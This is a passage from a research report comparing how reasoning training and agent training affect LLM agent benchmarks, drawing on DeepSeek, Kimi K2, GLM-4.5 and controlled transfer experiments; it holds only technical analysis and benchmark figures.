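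The model trained on general tasks improved substantially on all three tests, although it had not been trained on their environments or tools. Reinforcement learning on code and search did not improve results on any of them. V3.2-Exp's reinforcement learning had also included reasoning problems, so even reasoning training combined with two kinds of agent training did not improve general tool use.

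This is evidence that agent training does not teach one skill that transfers freely. It also makes it less likely that reasoning training alone would teach a model to use unfamiliar tools, since practice with other tools did not. But V3.2-Exp came from a separate training run, so the two models may have differed in more than the tasks they were trained on. The synthetic tasks also resemble the tests more closely than software repair does, since the synthetic tasks and the tests both involve looking things up and changing records through a set of tools. No model in the comparison had reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone.

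DeepSeek did train such a model, V3.2-Speciale, using reinforcement learning only on reasoning data and a weaker penalty for long answers. It beat the standard V3.2 by 99.2% to 92.5% on a Harvard-MIT mathematics contest and by 2701 to 2386 in Codeforces rating. Liu and colleagues report its results in mathematics, programming contests and question answering, but not on agent tasks, where a comparison with the standard V3.2 would be most useful for this report.

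### Scores before and after agent training

V4 is the newest DeepSeek model with a technical report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks, and Tool-Decathlon contains long tasks that involve many applications. The scores for V3.2 and V4-Pro are with thinking turned on, set to maximum for V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | R1 | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
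|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49% | 73% | 81% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 46% | 68% |
| Tool-Decathlon | – | 35% | 52% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72% | 82% | 90% |

Between V3 and R1, the score on short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) rose by 30 points and the score on real bugs by seven. Between R1 and V3.2, after DeepSeek added agent training, the score on short problems rose by about 17 points and the score on real bugs by 24. The larger gain on real bugs is what one would expect if agent training were responsible. The 17-point figure is approximate because the LiveCodeBench scores cover slightly different sets of problems.

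Besides agent training, V3.2 had more reasoning training than R1, and DeepSeek had continued pretraining its base model on nearly a trillion more tokens. DeepSeek used most of those tokens to introduce an attention mechanism that needs less compute. V3.2-Exp performed about as well with this mechanism as V3.1 had without it, so the extra pretraining probably explains little of the improvement. DeepSeek's software harness may have improved too, but V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% in every harness that DeepSeek tried.

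Turning off V3.2's thinking lowers its score on SWE-bench Verified only from 73.1% to 72.1%. Even without a chain of thought, V3.2 is far better at fixing real bugs than R1 was with one. Reasoning training may still have contributed, because both modes use the same weights and a model can keep what it learned from long reasoning even when it answers directly.

Thinking helps V3.2 more with less familiar tools, raising its score from 25.6% to 35.2% on Tool-Decathlon, from 26.5% to 38.0% on MCP-Mark and from 37.1% to 46.4% on Terminal-Bench. These gains are larger than the small difference METR found between V3 and R1 would suggest, which fits the idea that reasoning becomes more useful once a model can act as an agent. But the thinking mode also uses more inference compute, so the gains are not due to training alone. When thinking, V3.2 also often checked its work repeatedly, and in some tasks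 it ran out of context before it could finish.

V4-Pro shows how differently mathematics and agent work depend on written reasoning:

| V4-Pro benchmark | No thinking | Maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard-MIT mathematics contest, February 2026 | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 93.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| Tool-Decathlon | 46.3% | 51.8% |

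With thinking turned off, V4-Pro loses two thirds of its score in the mathematics contest but only about a tenth on each of the three agent benchmarks. An agent can run a program and read the error message instead of working out in advance what the program will do, so it may need less written reasoning to find its mistakes.

The smaller V4-Flash helps separate the effects of post-training from those of a better base model. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion. Its base model has more factual knowledge than V3.2's but is about equally good overall at mathematics and code, scoring higher on three of the six benchmarks in those subjects, lower on two and practically the same on one. After post-training, V4-Flash scores 57% on Terminal-Bench and 79% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46% and 73% for V3.2. Much of this improvement must come from post-training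 or from the longer context V4-Flash can use. V4-Pro, which has a much larger base model, reaches 68% on Terminal-Bench, even though the two V4 models are almost tied in the mathematics contest. A better base model can therefore also make a better agent without much change in contest mathematics.

These comparisons can't separate how much of the gain from V4's post-training came from reasoning training and how much from agent training, because DeepSeek again expanded both. It trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other areas, each by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one final model. The final model wrote its own attempts, and DeepSeek trained it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each next token.

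DeepSeek must therefore have had something close to three of the four models in the ideal experiment: a mathematics specialist, an agent specialist and a model that learned from both. Testing all three on the same agent tasks would show, at the scale of a leading open model, how well reasoning training works without agent training. The scores in *DeepSeek-V4* are for the combined model.

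## Kimi K2: agent training first, long reasoning later

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its models for agent tasks first and long reasoning later, the opposite order to DeepSeek. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had extensive training in tool use but did not write long chains of thought. An update in September improved its coding, and in November Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which reasons at length between tool calls. All three models have the same architecture and size, so comparing them shows how good an agent can be without long reasoning and roughly what long reasoning adds.

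### Simulated tools and users

Practice with real services is expensive and raises privacy problems, so Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, simulated most of it. They first collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. To make the synthetic tools, they divided broad categories, such as financial trading or robot control, into specific applications, then generated tools for each application, with a description of what each tool does.

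The Kimi K2 team then created thousands of agents, each consisting of instructions and a selection of tools. They gave every agent tasks ranging from simple to complex, each with a rubric that specified what counts as success, how the agent should use its tools, and where to check its progress.

Moonshot produced trajectories by having a language model play the user, with its own personality and way of talking, while a simulator stood in for the tools. The simulator kept track of what earlier calls had changed, so an order cancelled early in a conversation stayed cancelled. It also sometimes returned failures or partial results. Another language model graded each trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. For software tasks, where a simulation would be too inaccurate, the agents worked in real sandboxes that ran their code and the project's tests.

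This produced tens of thousands of examples, which K2 learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning with a length limit

K2's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, science, logic puzzles, programming contests, following complex instructions and repairing software. For the repair tasks, Moonshot turned GitHub issues and code changes into environments with tests, and could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. It paused the few attempts that took much longer than the rest and resumed them in the next round of training.

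For creative writing and other open-ended requests, which have no answer key, K2 compared pairs of its own responses against rubrics. Moonshot kept retraining K2 as a judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, so that its judgement would improve along with its other skills.

For each problem x, the model makes K attempts y₁ to y_K, and training minimizes

L = E[(1/K) Σᵢ (r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log(π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)))²]

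where r is an attempt's reward, r̄ the average reward over the K attempts, π_old the model that made the attempts and π the model in training. The squared term is zero when the log of the probability ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests, so that r̄ is 0.25, and τ is 1. The loss then pushes the model to make each successful attempt about 2.1 times as likely as before (e^0.75) and each failed one about 0.78 times as likely (e^−0.25). A larger τ keeps the new model closer to the old one.

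Reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Moonshot prevented this by setting a token limit for each kind of task, then cutting off and penalizing responses that exceeded it.

K2 therefore already had some reasoning training, with limits on the length of its answers. It had also been trained to imitate responses from K1.5, an earlier Moonshot model trained with reinforcement learning. Comparing K2 with K2 Thinking measures the effect of much longer reasoning and whatever training went with it, not the effect of adding reasoning training to a model that had none.

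### K2 beside the reasoning models of mid-2025

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, includes agent scores for K2 and several reasoning models released within a few months of it. K2's mathematics and science scores here come from Moonshot itself. τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-bench, and BrowseComp tests whether agents can find hard-to-locate facts on the web.

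| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 90.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.1% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.4% | 41.4% | 49.0% | 69.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.3% | 30.2% |
| τ-bench, shop | 73.9% | – | 77.0% | 70.4% |
| τ-bench, airline | 51.2% | – | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| BrowseComp | 7.9% | – | 7.6% | 49.7% |

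K2 was about 20 points behind all three reasoning models in contest mathematics. At fixing real bugs, it was within four points of o3 and well ahead of Gemini and R1-0528. In customer service, it was about level with o3 and Gemini. Some of its lead over Gemini in bug fixing comes from the harness, since Google reports about 60% for Gemini. The harness may also have lowered R1-0528's score.

A second comparison separates knowledge of code from skill as an agent. Bai and colleagues ran models on SWE-bench Verified in two ways, both without extended thinking. In one, the model wrote a single patch and could not test it. In the other, it could use a command line and an editor.

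| Model | Single patch | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 53.0% | 72.5% | +19.5 |

K2 and Claude Opus 4 fixed many more bugs when they could use tools than when they had to write a single patch without them. Tools hardly helped V3-0324, and Qwen3 did worse with them. K2's 15-point lead over V3-0324 on single patches could come from a better base model or more training on code, but its additional gain from tools is harder to explain without agent training. The comparison with Claude is less exact because Claude's score with tools comes from Anthropic's own setup.

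K2 did very badly at web research. Its lack of long reasoning can't fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons at length and did no better. OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools while reasoning, and it found the answer half the time. None of the reinforcement learning tasks that Bai and colleagues describe involves searching the web, so K2 may have lacked training for this kind of work.

### What K2 Thinking gained

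R1 did most of its reasoning before answering, whereas K2 Thinking alternates between reasoning and acting. For example, it might reason about a question, run a search, open a page, reconsider its hypothesis, and write code to check a figure. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a PhD-level mathematics problem that the model solved in 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls. Moonshot says the model can make 200 to 300 calls in a row without losing track of its goal, while earlier models got worse after 30 to 50.

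Moonshot AI's model cards for the September update (*Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*) and the November model (*Kimi K2 Thinking*) let readers follow the scores through all three releases. Moonshot ran the software benchmarks in the same harnesses each time.

| Benchmark | K2, July | K2, September | K2 Thinking, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 49.5% | 51.0% | 94.5% |
| Harvard-MIT mathematics contest, 2025 | 38.8% | 38.8% | 89.4% |
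| GPQA Diamond | 75.1% | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.7% | 56.1% | 83.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 69.2% | 71.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.3% | 55.9% | 61.1% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 31.3% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 37.5% | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| BrowseComp | 7.9% | 7.4% | 60.2% |

The September update is a useful natural experiment. Moonshot advertised it as an improvement in agentic coding and doubled the context window to 256,000 tokens, but the model still didn't reason at length. Its mathematics and science scores hardly changed, but it improved on all four software benchmarks, and on three of them it gained more than K2 Thinking did two months later.

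K2 Thinking gained 43 points on the AIME and 27 on short programming problems, but only two on SWE-bench Verified and three on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of two points for the September model. Multi-SWE-bench, which uses several programming languages, is the exception among the software benchmarks, with a gain of eight points for K2 Thinking and only two for the September update.

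Tools can also partly replace long reasoning. When the September model could run Python, its AIME score rose from 51% to 75%, closing more than half of the gap to K2 Thinking without tools. Its score in the Harvard-MIT contest rose from 39% to 70%. DeepSeek's V4-Pro likewise depended much less on written reasoning in agent tasks than in mathematics.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, comes close to the four-way design of the ideal experiment, except that it varies access to tools instead of agent training:

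| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| K2, September | 7.9% | 21.7% |
| K2 Thinking | 23.9% | 44.9% |

Whether tools and long reasoning seem to reinforce each other depends on how the gain from tools is measured. Tools add 21 points to K2 Thinking's score and 14 to the September model's, which suggests that they do. But tools multiply K2 Thinking's score by 1.9 and the September model's by 2.7, which suggests the opposite.

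### What else Moonshot changed

The largest improvement was in web research, where K2 Thinking went from 7% to 60% on BrowseComp, about twice the human baseline of 29%. Reasoning training can't be credited with all of this gain, because Moonshot trained K2 Thinking end to end to combine its reasoning with tool calls, which is agent training. The company has not disclosed its methods or data, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, so outsiders don't know how much of the new training consisted of searching the web.

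K2 Thinking may have been trained from the base model rather than from the earlier agent. Moonshot writes that it started with Kimi K2, but NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) lists Kimi-K2-Base as the starting point. If NVIDIA's listing is right, Moonshot may have repeated the agent training from the beginning, with different tasks, instead of adding long reasoning to a finished agent.

Inference compute also increased greatly. In the search tests, Moonshot allowed K2 Thinking up to 300 steps per question and 24,000 reasoning tokens per step, or 7.2 million tokens in total. It had capped each output at 8,192 tokens in most of its tests of the July model. Moonshot also trained K2 Thinking to run with most of its weights stored in four bits, which roughly doubles its speed but is unlikely to have raised any scores.

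These differences make the small gains on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench more informative than the large gain on BrowseComp. K2 Thinking had more training of some kind and used far more inference compute than the September model, yet it fixed only two more bugs per hundred. Long reasoning is very unlikely to have contributed more than that, unless something else in the new training made the model worse at fixing bugs.

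### K2 Thinking's task horizon

METR measured a horizon of 58 minutes for K2 Thinking in version 1.0 of its suite, and 12 minutes at an 80% success rate. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Yet its horizon was about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes), which METR had added to its measurements in April, and a third of that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes), added on the same day as K2 Thinking.

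K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but its horizon was 38% shorter. One possible reason is that Moonshot's agent training, which included thousands of GitHub issues, prepared the model better for that benchmark than for METR's tasks. METR also ran the model through an outside company, Novita AI, and any faults in Novita's setup would have lowered the result. METR needs a provider that runs open models correctly and keeps no data, because many of its tasks are private.

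METR has not published a horizon for either of the earlier K2 models, so we can't tell how much of K2 Thinking's 58-minute horizon came from long reasoning. The closest comparison among reasoning models is R1-0528, which had a horizon of 31 minutes in METR's June report. K2 Thinking's horizon is nearly twice as long, as we would expect if agent training helped. However, the confidence interval for R1-0528 extends to 64 minutes, and the two models also differ in their base models and harnesses.

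### GLM-4.5's separate specialists

Zhipu AI came closer than Moonshot to training the two skills separately. For GLM-4.5, it made separate specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, starting each with a small set of examples containing long chains of thought. Zhipu trained the reasoning specialist on mathematics, code and science, later switching to problems that the model had failed in eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512. It trained the agent specialist on web research and software repair. Zhipu then collected millions of responses from the specialists and trained the base model to imitate them.

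Before splitting the training, Zhipu had midtrained GLM-4.5 on code repositories, worked solutions to reasoning problems and synthetic agent trajectories, so the specialists differed less than their names suggest. *GLM-4.5* gives results for the merged model but not for each specialist, so the most informative comparison is again missing.

Zhipu found that training its model to imitate correct tool calls one step at a time limited the model's ability to solve real problems. In these exercises, the model saw a task and the correct tool calls so far, and earned a reward only if its next call matched the reference exactly, so it never had to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Zhipu therefore added exercises in which the model attempted a whole task with live tools, sometimes while talking to a simulated user, and earned a reward only for finishing.

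Zhipu also reports that reinforcement learning on web research and software repair improved general tool use and performance on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek found no such transfer from code and search to general tool use. DeepSeek's result is the better evidence because Zhipu gives no scores for its claim, but both could be right. Zhipu stopped any attempt that contained a badly formatted tool call and gave it no reward, and a model that learns to format its calls correctly will do better with any tool.

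GLM-4.5 is also a useful comparison for K2, because it had both agent training and long reasoning and uses the same number of parameters per token. It scored 21 points higher than K2 on the 2024 AIME, 18 points higher on BrowseComp and six to nine points higher on τ-bench, but one point lower on SWE-bench Verified. In Zhipu's table it also leads by 12.5 points on Terminal-Bench, but most of that lead seems to come from the harness. With a newer harness, the July version of K2 scored 37.5%, about two points below the 39.9% that Moonshot AI lists for GLM-4.5.

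No open developer has published enough for others to repeat one of these stages without the other. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviews the reports on K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax's M2 and two other models, and finds that all five relied mainly on synthetic data for agentic reinforcement learning. None of the developers released the data or explained in detail how they made it.

### The two orders side by side

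The table compares what each kind of training added to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Moonshot never published scores for K2 without agent training, so the table uses V3-0324 instead, which has a similar architecture and also does not reason at length.

| What the developer added | Models compared | LiveCodeBench (points) | SWE-bench Verified (points) | Share of remaining bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
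| Reasoning, before agent training | V3 and R1 | +30 | +7 | 12% |
| Reasoning, after agent training | K2 (September) and K2 Thinking | +27 | +2 | 7% |
| Agent training, before long reasoning | V3-0324 and K2 (July) | +7 | +27 | 44% |
| Agent training, after reasoning | R1 and V3.2 | +17 | +24 | 47% |

The last column accounts for higher-scoring models having less room to improve. Whichever came first, agent training is associated with fixing almost half of the bugs that the earlier model had missed, and long reasoning with about a tenth. On short programming problems, long reasoning is associated with the larger gain in both orders.

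The rows for agent training are less certain. V3.2 had both agent training and more reasoning training than R1, and K2 and V3-0324 have different base models and developers. The K2 row for reasoning may also understate the value of reasoning training, since K2 had already been trained on mathematics and logic before July. Any improvement in fixing bugs that came from that earlier training is counted in the table as agent training.

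In the invented example, reasoning training helped a model much more if it could already act. The software repair results don't show this effect, since long reasoning added even less to K2 than to V3. The web research results might show it. Neither K2's agent training nor Gemini's reasoning was enough for BrowseComp, while o3 and K2 Thinking, which had learned to reason while using tools, did well. But K2 and Gemini could also have lacked practice at searching.

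For a developer who wants strong reasoning with little autonomy, which kind of training is left out matters more than the order. R1 was excellent at contest mathematics but a mediocre software agent. The July version of K2 was a much better software agent than R1 despite being worse at mathematics, so withholding long reasoning would have done little to limit K2's autonomy in software work.

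## Controlled tests of transfer from mathematics and code to agent tasks

DeepSeek and Moonshot changed several things between releases, so comparing their models' scores can't isolate the effect of one kind of training. Controlled experiments isolate it by training copies of one base model on different data, then testing them on kinds of task absent from that data. Improvement on those tasks is called transfer. If reasoning training were enough to make models better agents, training on mathematics should also improve their use of tools.

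Academic groups can usually afford such experiments only on small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Most of their tests also require a single answer rather than a series of actions.

### Learning mathematics by imitation or by reward

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning for 140 steps, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for correct answers. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning, to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

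| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at contest mathematics, but imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Trouble following instructions would be a serious handicap for an agent, because a harness works only if the model keeps to the required format.

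To measure transfer with a single number, Huan and colleagues first average the relative gains within a group of tests:

ΔR = (1/n) Σ (model's score − base model's score) / base model's score

The transfer index is 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(mathematics tests), where ΔR is the relative gain. An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain within it, and a negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics. The reported index on other reasoning tests is 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation. On tests that need little reasoning, such as IFEval, it is 29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation. Among the published models listed, every one trained by imitation has a negative index on these tests, and all but one of those trained by reinforcement learning have a positive index.

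The index divides by the base model's score, so it gives too much weight to tests on which the base model did badly. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the reinforcement-learning copy's relative gain on the other reasoning tests. The published scores give an index of 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation, which doesn't match the reported figures and would put imitation slightly ahead. Excluding ACPBench lowers the index to about 15 for reinforcement learning and slightly below zero for imitation.

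ACPBench is the only test in the study that Huan and colleagues describe as agent planning. They used only its multiple-choice questions, so the model never carried out a plan or saw the result of an action. The base model scored 10.7%, which is so low for multiple choice that it was probably failing to format its answers correctly. Much of the apparent gain in planning may therefore come from better formatting.

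Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer of reinforcement learning to how little it changes the model. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the base model, a measure of how differently the two predict the next token. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had a divergence of 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for a third copy, which imitated the larger model's answers without long reasoning. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning copy departed from the base model's preferred tokens in 14 places, while the copy that had imitated long reasoning did so in 158, often with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematical argument.

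This fits how the two methods work. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model produced itself, so it mostly changes what affects the reward. Imitation trains the model to copy every word choice of its teacher, whether or not that choice helped solve the problem. But the imitation runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which could have caused some of the drift. Experiments that add reasoning by imitation are therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning on the same problems would do.

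### From mathematics to code and other subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects that require a lot of knowledge. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems, in a single pass of about 625 batches, and then tested it on 16 benchmarks.

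The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two areas combined. It improved at code but got worse at questions about medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics and code both proceed by exact logical steps, while a legal question requires weighing incomplete or conflicting information. None of the three copies improved significantly overall outside its own area.

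An agent has to do both. Editing a function is like a programming exercise, but working out what a user wants from a vague complaint is more like the legal question. If this explanation is right, mathematics practice would help with only part of an agent's work.

The result does not hold equally for all models. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had also already learned long reasoning by imitating R1, so the experiment measured the effect of further reasoning training, which may be smaller than the effect of the initial training.

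In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two larger base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time until accuracy stopped improving. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from another subject. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output without running it improved much only when the models trained on the same kind of problem.

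Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects are common in pretraining data, so the model already has the knowledge and almost any reasoning training brings it out. Training in other subjects raised scores much more on easy programming tests than on the harder LiveCodeBench.

Training on harder mathematics can even reduce performance on other tasks. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The hard problems raised its AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on the simple programs in HumanEval was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. Developers who train a model to be as good as possible at mathematics may therefore weaken its other skills unless they mix in other data.

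In these experiments, a model trained on all six subjects usually matched or beat the models trained on one. Cheng and colleagues also compared their final 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on all six, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size that another group had trained mainly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero did better on the AIME, scoring 47.5% to the six-subject model's 34.9%. But on zebra puzzles, in which a solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house, it scored 0.5%, while the six-subject model scored 45.2%.

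These experiments show that training on mathematics often improves a model's performance on short programming tasks. They provide almost no evidence about agents, because none of the tests requires the model to act in an environment.

### Mathematics with a Python interpreter

*rStar2-Agent* includes a test of tool use after mathematics training. Researchers at Microsoft first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base to follow instructions and call tools, without teaching it to reason at length. They then trained it with 510 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, letting it run Python code and see the results.

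| Test | After fine-tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.1% | 60.9% |
| BFCL v3 (calling a variety of tools) | 63.1% | 60.8% |
| IFEval | 83.7% | 83.4% |

The model became excellent at mathematics and considerably better at science, but its score for tool use fell by 2.3 points. This narrowed its lead over DeepSeek-V3, which scored 57.6%, though the Microsoft researchers describe the remaining lead as strong generalization. The model had practised calling a tool throughout training but did not get better at calling others. Similarly, in DeepSeek's experiment, practice on code and search did not improve general tool use.

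BFCL v3 mainly tests whether a model makes the right function calls, which the model had already learned from fine-tuning. Better reasoning could still help in a long task where the agent has to diagnose a failure. The result is good evidence that mathematics training doesn't teach the mechanics of tool use, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help agents at all.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from tool practice to reasoning, looks stronger. On the AIME, the Microsoft researchers' model beat the best run without tools on the same base model by 30 points, after about a quarter as many training steps. But the model could also use a Python interpreter during the test, as it could on the science questions. Some of its advantage on the AIME comes from letting a program do the arithmetic or try thousands of cases, rather than from better reasoning by the model itself.

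In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit extends beyond mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then tested them on WebInstruct, which has questions from subjects including physics, biology, business and philosophy. The smaller model scored 73.6%, compared with 60.4% for Qwen2.5-7B without this training or tools. The larger one scored 82.3%, compared with 68.5%.

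Tool access alone can't explain these gains. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the interpreter than without it, falling from 60.4% to 52.3% on WebInstruct and from 51.9% to 18.0% on MATH-500. Learning to use the tool properly also seems to have mattered for transfer. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of the reward that encouraged correctly formatted tool calls, training still raised the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME from 3.2% to 37.5%, but its WebInstruct score was 60.2%, about the same as with no training.

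Chen and colleagues' experiment did not include a model trained on the same mathematics problems without the interpreter. Huan and colleagues' model gained 15 points in science from training on mathematics alone, so ordinary reasoning practice may have produced much of the improvement that Chen and colleagues attribute to tools.

Training with tools can also make a model worse at using them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems over several turns with a tool. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of the reference model without tools. The model called the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

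The cause is how the reward spreads over an attempt. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem, each two turns long, and four of them succeed. Every token in a successful attempt gets a weight of +1 and every token in a failed attempt gets −1. If the successful attempts contain 40 tokens of tool calls per turn and the failed ones 60, the weights on tool calls add up to

8 × 40 − 8 × 60 = −160

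On balance, the update discourages tool calls, even those that worked in attempts that failed because of a later mistake. Failed calls make this worse because the model tends to try again, which lengthens failed attempts and gives them more influence on the update. Correcting the weights and rehearsing successful calls raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 points.

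A weak result from agent training may therefore reflect a flaw in the training method rather than a limit on what practice with tools can teach. A flawed method may also explain why *rStar2-Agent* found no gain, although it tried to avoid this problem by favouring successful attempts with few tool errors.

### From office work to software

Agent training could also transfer from one kind of agent work to another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long office tasks that required several tools but no software engineering. The model still improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems that usually require changes to several files.

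The public version of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 problems. If the researchers used all of them, the gain is about 42 more solved problems, or roughly 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ritchie and colleagues explain the transfer by four habits that long tasks of any kind require:

- choosing the next goal
- gathering the information needed for it
- keeping to the overall objective
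- checking the result against the environment

They compared trajectories from before and after training and found improvements in all four habits, in both office work and software repositories. An agent that has learned to reread a client's instructions before sending a spreadsheet might also reread a bug report before submitting a fix. If so, agent training teaches something more general than how to use particular tools.

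The trajectory comparison supports this explanation but can't confirm it, because a model that solves more problems will usually also look better at choosing goals and checking results, whatever the reason it improved. Training a copy of the model for the same length of time on mathematics, or on many short office tasks, would show whether the length and form of the tasks caused the improvement.

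Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in showing that a small number of expert-written tasks is widely useful, so an independent replication would be useful. Their finding is compatible with DeepSeek's negative result if transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. The office tasks required several tools and a long sequence of goals, so training on them may prepare a model for software better than training on software prepares it for unfamiliar services.

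### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

A few hundred tasks seem too few to teach a model much about software. The model may already have had the skill, and the training may have made it use that skill more reliably. Researchers disagree about how far this is true of reinforcement learning in general.

Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

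pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on the first and no chance on the second, so its average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained model. The training made the model much more reliable but left it able to solve fewer problems.

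According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models given many attempts caught up with versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggested that the training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. Other researchers then obtained large gains in mathematics with random rewards or a single training problem, neither of which could teach much mathematics. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, so experiments on Qwen may exaggerate how much unused ability base models have.

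In reply, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that longer training can produce strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling, particularly on tasks where it starts weak. Cheng and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter one never did. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining data, training expanded what both sizes could solve.

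Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Sampling more randomly from the trained model improved its results at large k, so some of the apparent loss of ability was only a loss of variety. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a base model given many attempts will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning.

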